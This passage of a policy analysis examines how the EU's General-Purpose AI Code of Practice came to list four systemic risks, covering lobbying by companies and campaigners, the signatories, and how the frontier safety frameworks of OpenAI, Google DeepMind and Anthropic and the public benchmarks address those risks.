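| Google, February 2025 | List only risks that developers can mitigate effectively at the model level | Compulsory outside assessment contradicts the Act and could expose trade secrets | Limit duties on opt-outs and datasets to "reasonable efforts" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Confine risk evaluation to the model, not the products built on it | Recognise looser forms, such as rewards for reporting flaws | Remove two measures that reverse the burden of proof |
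| Microsoft, April 2025 | Move harmful manipulation off the main list | Make it optional | Revise the rules on honouring opt-outs |

Google sent its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* to the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). The summary has one sentence on the choice of risks. On the same day, Google sent members of the Bundestag a one-page paper, *AI Act Code of Practice*, in which it complained about copyright, disclosure and outside assessment but named no specific risk.

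Google's criterion was that developers should be able to mitigate a listed risk at the model level, which supports a short list less than it seems to. Hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks suggest that only the developer of a closed model can reliably reduce its bias, so discrimination in hiring would meet this criterion fairly well. Loss of control would meet it less easily, since no developer yet has a dependable remedy for it.

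In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the chairs to remove harmful manipulation from the list. It argued that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, that it depends on how companies deploy a model and is hard to measure before deployment, and that Article 5 of the Act already prohibits manipulative systems. Microsoft sent the paper to the economy ministry on 8 April 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). Its earlier two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, did not ask the chairs to remove any risk.

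Microsoft used the chairs' own reasons for shortening the list, specificity and better-suited laws, to argue against keeping manipulation on it. The chairs did not accept those reasons in this case, and manipulation stayed on the main list in July. Microsoft's point about measurement was weaker, because researchers can measure a model's persuasiveness in controlled conversations, though such tests cannot show how a finished product will affect its users.

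The direct evidence that companies sought to remove discrimination from the list comes from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Google and Microsoft, in confidential papers to Member States, used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The groups concluded that the two competitors had coordinated, which is likely, although both could have copied the sentence from a trade association's draft.

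Meta opposed the Code as a whole. Its head of global policy, Joel Kaplan, announced in February 2025 that the company would not sign (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). In a confidential paper on the second draft, Meta called the text "regulatory overreach". The AI Office invited OpenAI and other companies to the provider workshops, and OpenAI later signed the Code.

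Trade associations focused on cost and confidentiality. CCIA (2024), which represents large technology companies, warned that the second draft would put trade secrets at risk and that some of its measures would threaten model security. In spring 2025, twelve European digital associations called the third draft an encouraging but insufficient step and criticised its reporting duties, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

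On the day the final text appeared, the German association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the simpler Code but criticised the "tightened" obligation to search openly for risks beyond those listed. Susanne Dehmel, a member of its management board, argued that companies would face new legal uncertainty because risks to fundamental rights and society are ambiguously defined and there are hardly any established methods for assessing them. Her complaint about methods is fair for risks such as those to democratic processes, but much less so for discrimination in hiring, where researchers have run tests for years.

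Companies took different positions on the list. Hugging Face, which was invited to the provider workshops, went further than Google or Microsoft and objected to three of the four remaining entries.

Copyright seems to have mattered more to the industry than the systemic-risk rules. A non-profit employee told Corporate Europe Observatory that resistance to outside evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". If so, the big companies may not have needed to press very hard on the risk list.

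### Governments

In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments that the Code should not be adopted in its current form (Bertuzzi and Whitford, *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reports that the standards at issue concerned transparency, risk mitigation and copyright. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* quotes the letter's description of the Code as "excessively burdensome".

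The chairs had removed discrimination from the main list weeks before the letter, so the letter cannot have been the reason. But American pressure had begun even earlier. In February, Vice-President JD Vance had warned at a summit in Paris against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Benifei suspected that this climate might have contributed to the weakening of the March draft. An AI Office official told Kroet in May that American companies had not changed their attitude to the Code since the change of administration, but a government can influence the Commission without any company changing its behaviour.

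The Member States had more influence on the creation of codes of practice than on the content of this one. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the most capable models, and codes of practice entered the Act in the negotiations that followed. During the drafting, the AI Board mostly advised, and the national authorities that would enforce the Act were not yet operating. The Board joined the Commission in confirming that the final Code was adequate (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The governments therefore accepted its list of four risks, but this does not show that any of them had asked for it.

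### Who got what

| Demand | Made by | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move discrimination off the main list | Google, Microsoft | Done | Unchanged |
| Put fundamental rights on the main list | Civil society groups, lawmakers | Refused | Refused |
| Put abuse imagery on the main list | Civil society groups | On the secondary list | Still on the secondary list |
| Replace optional selection with investigation | Civil society groups | Conditional duty | Compulsory search, but the provider decides the result |
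| Move harmful manipulation off the main list | Microsoft | Still listed | Still listed, with new wording |
| Move loss of control and weapons off the main list | Hugging Face | Still listed | Still listed |
| Make outside testing optional | Google, Microsoft | Required | Normally required, with exceptions |

No group got everything it wanted. The two large companies succeeded on discrimination but not on manipulation. Campaigners and lawmakers failed to lengthen the main list, but signatories must now investigate the subjects these groups cared about. A signatory that never considers discrimination, for example, breaks its commitment. This is still less demanding for companies than a longer main list would have been, since each signatory decides whether the risk is systemic.

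On 9 July, the day before the Code was published, a cross-party group in Parliament protested to the Commission against "the weakening of risk assessment and mitigation provisions" and the last-minute removal of public transparency, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*. After publication, Benifei and Michael McNamara, who chaired Parliament's working group on the Act, acknowledged the lobbying and geopolitical pressure but thought the text balanced industry's concerns and civil society's demands, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

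Their protest and their praise can both be right, because the search for unlisted risks became stricter between March and July while the public's right to see the results remained weak. Industry reactions were also mixed. The Business Software Alliance found the final text more flexible and workable (BSA (2025)), but CCIA still saw "a disproportionate burden on AI providers", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025).

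### The dispute over the provider workshops

On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation based on interviews with insiders and lobbying papers. They argued that large technology companies had "structural advantages". The AI Office had invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of the invited organisations. About 350 other organisations had no access to these meetings. Sources told the groups that the AI Office had promised to send the other participants the minutes but had not done so.

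In the meetings open to everyone, participants submitted questions beforehand on an online platform and voted on them. They could not unmute themselves or comment during the discussion. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 told the investigators that civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft, and learned there that only minor changes were still possible. But Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

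The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is wrong, because the Commission had itself announced separate workshops for providers, explaining that they are the Code's main addressees.

That justification is a better defence than the denial. Article 56(3) of the Act allows the AI Office to invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of codes, while civil society, industry and academics may "support the process". Providers also know their models best, and a voluntary code achieves little if nobody signs it. These are good reasons to consult providers separately, but they do not justify withholding minutes or postponing a civil society workshop until after the draft that removed discrimination from the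 main list.

Companies had another advantage, unrelated to the number of meetings, because the Code needed their signatures. They could threaten not to sign, while campaign groups had no equivalent threat. Meta's refusal to sign left the Code without one of the largest developers it was written for, whereas the departure of Reporters Without Borders removed a critic. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), by a former Commission director and a researcher at The Future Society, argued that officials had made signatures "the currency of the Code's success".

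Nemitz and Oueslati also wrote on 30 June that the Commission had given a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest text. They published no documents to support this. If they were right, the companies saw the requirement to search for unlisted risks before others did and did not stop it, or perhaps accepted it in return for changes elsewhere.

Another complaint concerned the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Wavestone was a partner of Microsoft, that Accenture owned Intellera, and that the Centre's paying members included the big technology companies. In June 2025, the campaign groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies (Euronews). Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and handled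 stakeholder relations, but also reviewed or summarised written comments. A summary can make one argument prominent and leave out another, but nobody has produced an example of this happening to the risk list.

### What the timing can establish

Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to become optional, and the chairs then made it optional. The companies may have influenced the change, but the sequence does not prove it. The AI Office had questioned in December whether the lists belonged in the Code at all, so someone there was thinking about the legal definition before the companies sent their February papers to Berlin. The chairs could have made the same change without the companies' requests, by applying the word "specific" more strictly.

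The chairs' first draft already had a secondary list of risks that signatories "may" consider, so companies did not need to invent a weaker category. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, suggested that the second draft created the division between compulsory and optional risks, and with it an opening for lobbyists.

Timing does not prove that the campaigners succeeded either. The negotiators wrote their letter in March, Benifei met the AI Office, the civil society groups sent their own letter, and the final text required a wider search. Anyone who accepts timing as proof that Google and Microsoft had discrimination removed would also have to accept it as proof that the lawmakers and campaigners obtained the compulsory search. The case for company influence is somewhat stronger in one respect, because that removal matched a specific request, while nobody outside the process is known to have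 proposed the three-step search that the chairs adopted.

Two outcomes suggest that companies did not dictate the list. Manipulation stayed on it after Microsoft's April paper, and the duty to look for unlisted risks grew stricter while the American government was attacking the whole Code. But companies may have cared more about other concessions, such as those on copyright and publication, so losing on one entry does not show that they lacked influence overall.

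The chairs gave no reasons for the changes they made between March and July, beyond general references to trade-offs and legal constraints. When Virkkunen presented the final Code, she called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" (IAPP), but did not specify whose needs had shaped which provision. That would be clear from the minutes of the provider workshops, the written comments on the third draft, the versions that circulated between March and July, and the AI Office's legal advice.

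## What providers have assessed under the final list

Since August 2025, signatories with models classed as posing systemic risk have had to assess cyber offence, weapons risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Their full reports go to the AI Office, so outsiders see only what each company chooses to publish. By mid-2026, the published frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI covered all four risks, though their coverage of manipulation was the least developed. None of the three companies presented discrimination as a systemic risk.

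### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral AI, were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the European Commission's list had 21 full signatories, plus xAI. Accexible, for example, appears in an older copy of the list but not in the September one. The Commission does not explain why the list became shorter.

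xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign only the safety chapter (Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)). It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign at all. The companies that signed can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported, and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

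A company can sign the code without having a model that the systemic-risk rules cover. The chairs expected those rules to cover 5 to 15 providers, so if they were right, at least seven of the 22 signatories have no such model. Meta has not signed, but it must still assess systemic risks if it has a model they cover.

### What the Commission approved

The Commission and the AI Board confirmed the Code as an adequate way to comply with the Act on 1 August 2025. The approval covers twelve commitments in the three chapters and the appendices on identifying systemic risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. It therefore includes the list of four systemic risks.

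The decision is a modest endorsement, because a code with discrimination on its main list could also have been adequate. It therefore does not settle the dispute between the chairs and their critics over what "specific to" means. The Code remains subject to monitoring, evaluation and possible adaptation, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### What the companies have published

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025. Seven of them had signed at least the safety chapter of the Code. Mistral was not among the twelve, but it may still have a framework, since the Code requires signatories to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

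| Company and document | Four listed risks | Level set for manipulation | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | All covered | None; the approach is "exploratory" | None named |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | All covered, with loss of control treated as misalignment | One critical level, no lower one | Continuing search for other domains |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | All covered | Part of a tiered system | Discrimination and child safety, studied separately |

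OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the framework that the Code requires, and also the company's framework under a Californian law on frontier AI. It copies the Code's definitions of cyber offence and weapons risks almost word for word, and sets three tiers for each, described by what a model can do. At the second weapons tier, for instance, a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

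OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools people had in 2021. Google instead considers what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, and it expects its own contribution to the risk to be low if similar models are available with few safeguards (Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026)). The same model could therefore look dangerous under OpenAI's method and nearly harmless under Google's. The Code permits both methods because the chairs did not specify a baseline.

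Google's "critical" capability levels mark the minimum abilities at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels, which are meant to catch significant risks earlier. These cover weapons risks and the domain that combines AI research and misalignment, but so far not cyber offence or manipulation.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and automated research. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, covers all four of the Code's risks. OpenAI's legal document also follows the Code's list more closely than its voluntary one does.

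xAI's Risk Management Framework dates from 20 August 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which sets five companies' policies beside the Code's rules on identifying risks. xAI thus had a framework in place months before the Grok images appeared. The institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also examined DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but had no framework from them to compare (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025)). None of these three Chinese developers is on the Commission's list of signatories.

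The highest tiers may soon need rewriting. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the older policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. It paused work on the model and announced that it would rewrite the policy (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Code requires signatories to define at least one tier that the model has not reached. If "critical" corresponds to tier 3, the highest tier for cyber offence in OpenAI's governance framework, a model that reached it would leave OpenAI without such a tier.

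### How manipulation came back

The Code seems to have made the most difference for manipulation. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It dropped the category in the second version, dated 15 April 2025, and left the subject to its usage rules and misuse investigations. The chairs had manipulation on the main list at the time and kept it there in July. OpenAI then signed the Code and brought manipulation back in its governance framework.

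Manipulation returned to OpenAI's framework in a less developed form than the other risks. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for weapons risks, cyber offence and loss of control, but is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach to manipulation. The framework's risk tiers include a heading for manipulation but no tiers under it. The final Code requires capability tiers for all four listed risks and an estimate for each identified risk. Judging by the public document, OpenAI does not yet meet either requirement for manipulation, though the full version that the AI Office receives may contain more.

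OpenAI's reason is that monitoring after release deals better with influence operations than testing a model beforehand. Microsoft had made a similar argument when it asked the chairs to remove the entry. But a provider could run conversation experiments like those of Hackenburg and colleagues before release and also monitor the product afterwards.

OpenAI also describes the risk more narrowly than the Code does. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion. The Code also covers deceiving a single person who makes high-stakes decisions.

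Google moved in the opposite direction on 22 September 2025, when it introduced a critical level for harmful manipulation in the third version of its framework (Google DeepMind (2025)). The level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025)). A company representative told Axios that Google had developed new evaluations that include human participants. Google's definition depends on misuse, so unintended manipulation would fall outside this level.

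Anthropic was the last of the three to include harmful manipulation. In December 2025, it announced its compliance framework and listed cyber offence, weapons threats, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. By 23 July 2026, its description of the same framework included harmful manipulation.

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the Code influenced these changes. Google published its new level less than two months after the Commission confirmed the Code, but attributed the update to its work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving practice. The link is somewhat clearer for Anthropic, which in December presented its framework as a response to the Californian law on catastrophic risks and later added a risk that the Code requires providers to assess.

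### The search for unlisted risks

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four in the Code, and all three companies have written about this. Google considers "a wide range of risks", drawing on its internal lists, its own experts and outside research. It then names the domains where severe harm seems most likely and continues to assess whether there are others. OpenAI refers to "a variety of structured processes" and consults academics, industry bodies and governments. Both companies have arrived at the same four subjects as the Code.

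One reason may be OpenAI's definition of systemic risk, which includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A pathogen or an attack on a power grid could reach these thresholds, while no single decision by a biased hiring tool would come close. The definition is not limited to such incidents, but the document names no systemic risk of any other kind.

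Anthropic studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity, and publishes research on discriminatory outputs. It lists this work separately from its two frameworks, so the frameworks' tiers and release conditions do not apply to it. Google similarly leaves other risks to its general responsibility practices. Companies can therefore test for bias and still send the AI Office an assessment of only the four listed risks.

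These documents do not show whether the companies considered discrimination under the Code and rejected it, or hardly considered it. Only the AI Office receives their account of how they searched for risks.

The chairs removed automated AI research from the main list in December 2024, but all three companies still assess it for their own reasons. Google has critical levels for it because it thinks that faster research could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general. Anthropic has a threshold for automated research in its voluntary policy. OpenAI describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement", which suggests that its work on self-improvement is the most developed.

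### What public tests can show

*Bench-2-CoP* examined whether the best-known public benchmarks are adequate for assessing these risks. The researchers reviewed documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to find out which benchmarks the companies used, and selected six with 194,955 questions. They then compared three language models with human experts on 597 questions and used the one that agreed with the experts most, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort every question by the capabilities and tendencies in the Code.

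| Listed risk | Questions related to it | Questions on the central capability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Weapons | 3,396 | 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

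The first row is misleading because manipulation appears to have the most questions only because *Bench-2-CoP* counts questions on false statements and bias towards it. On this basis, the paper concludes that benchmarks cover 88.2 percent of the risk. But a wrong answer to a history question, for example, is not manipulation. The total also counts some questions more than once, since a question can belong to several categories. Nearly all the questions under loss of control (813 of 844) concern misalignment, and most of those test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams.

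The researchers found many more questions on discriminatory bias, 56,249 in all, or more than a quarter of the whole set. Over 96 percent come from one benchmark, BBQ, which covers nine protected characteristics and reflects a mainly Western idea of bias. Even so, in 2025 developers had far more shared material for testing discrimination, which the chairs removed from the list, than for testing loss of control, which they kept. These counts give some support to Hugging Face's complaint that small developers lacked common methods for loss of control.

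The study is less informative about what large companies do. Its six benchmarks are mostly written examinations. The researchers left out coding tests as irrelevant to safety, and they left out SecureBio although their survey showed that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. Large developers run their own evaluations, often with tools and in simulated networks, and publish some results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The finding that no question tested a model's ability to evade oversight therefore applies to these six benchmarks. It supports the narrower conclusion that a provider could not assess the four listed risks with well-known public benchmarks alone.

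### What the AI Office has asked for and published

The AI Office has access to evidence that outsiders cannot see. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, it sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

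The Commission's later questions have concentrated on the risks that became urgent in 2026. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how they had changed their risk assessments, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In an open letter that the newsletter also describes, three civil society organisations objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results. This reliance on providers' own declarations also weakens the search for unlisted risks.

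The European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of Commitment 8, on 28 October 2026. It includes a checklist and explains how a provider should divide four responsibilities for systemic risk among its staff: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Clear responsibilities help with any risk a provider has identified, but the commitment applies only to systemic risk, so a provider that has concluded that discrimination is not systemic does not have to assign them for it.

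The AI Office's clearest recent work on fundamental rights falls under the rules for high-risk systems. With input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, it drafted a template for the impact assessments that certain users of these systems must complete from 2 December 2027, and invited comments until 15 January 2027. The chairs preferred to address discrimination through these rules, but the template does not apply to the developers of the underlying models.

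Two subjects that the chairs had left off the main list, or treated only as examples, have also come up in the Act's advisory bodies. On 16 November 2026 the AI Office presented a survey of technological developments, including automated AI research, to the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society. Members discussed AI companions as a possible subject for future work, which could cover effects on mental health and unintended manipulation. They also elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, one of the organisations that had criticised the Code's treatment of fundamental rights, as one of two co-chairs.

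### When the list could change

The four entries have not changed since July 2025. The chairs recommended a review about every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027, counting from publication. Until a review, signatories can use the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to settle questions about how the text applies, but the taskforce exists to make companies apply the existing text consistently.

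Company frameworks change faster than the Code. OpenAI has promised to assess its governance framework at least every 12 months, and Google has published four versions of its framework since May 2024 (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). Reviewers in 2027 will therefore probably find that companies differ even more in how they define and grade the four risks.

They should also be better able to judge the list than the chairs were, because the AI Office will by then hold up to two years of Model Reports. If all the signatories found only the four listed risks, the Office could check whether they had tested others against the Act's definition or had considered only those four.
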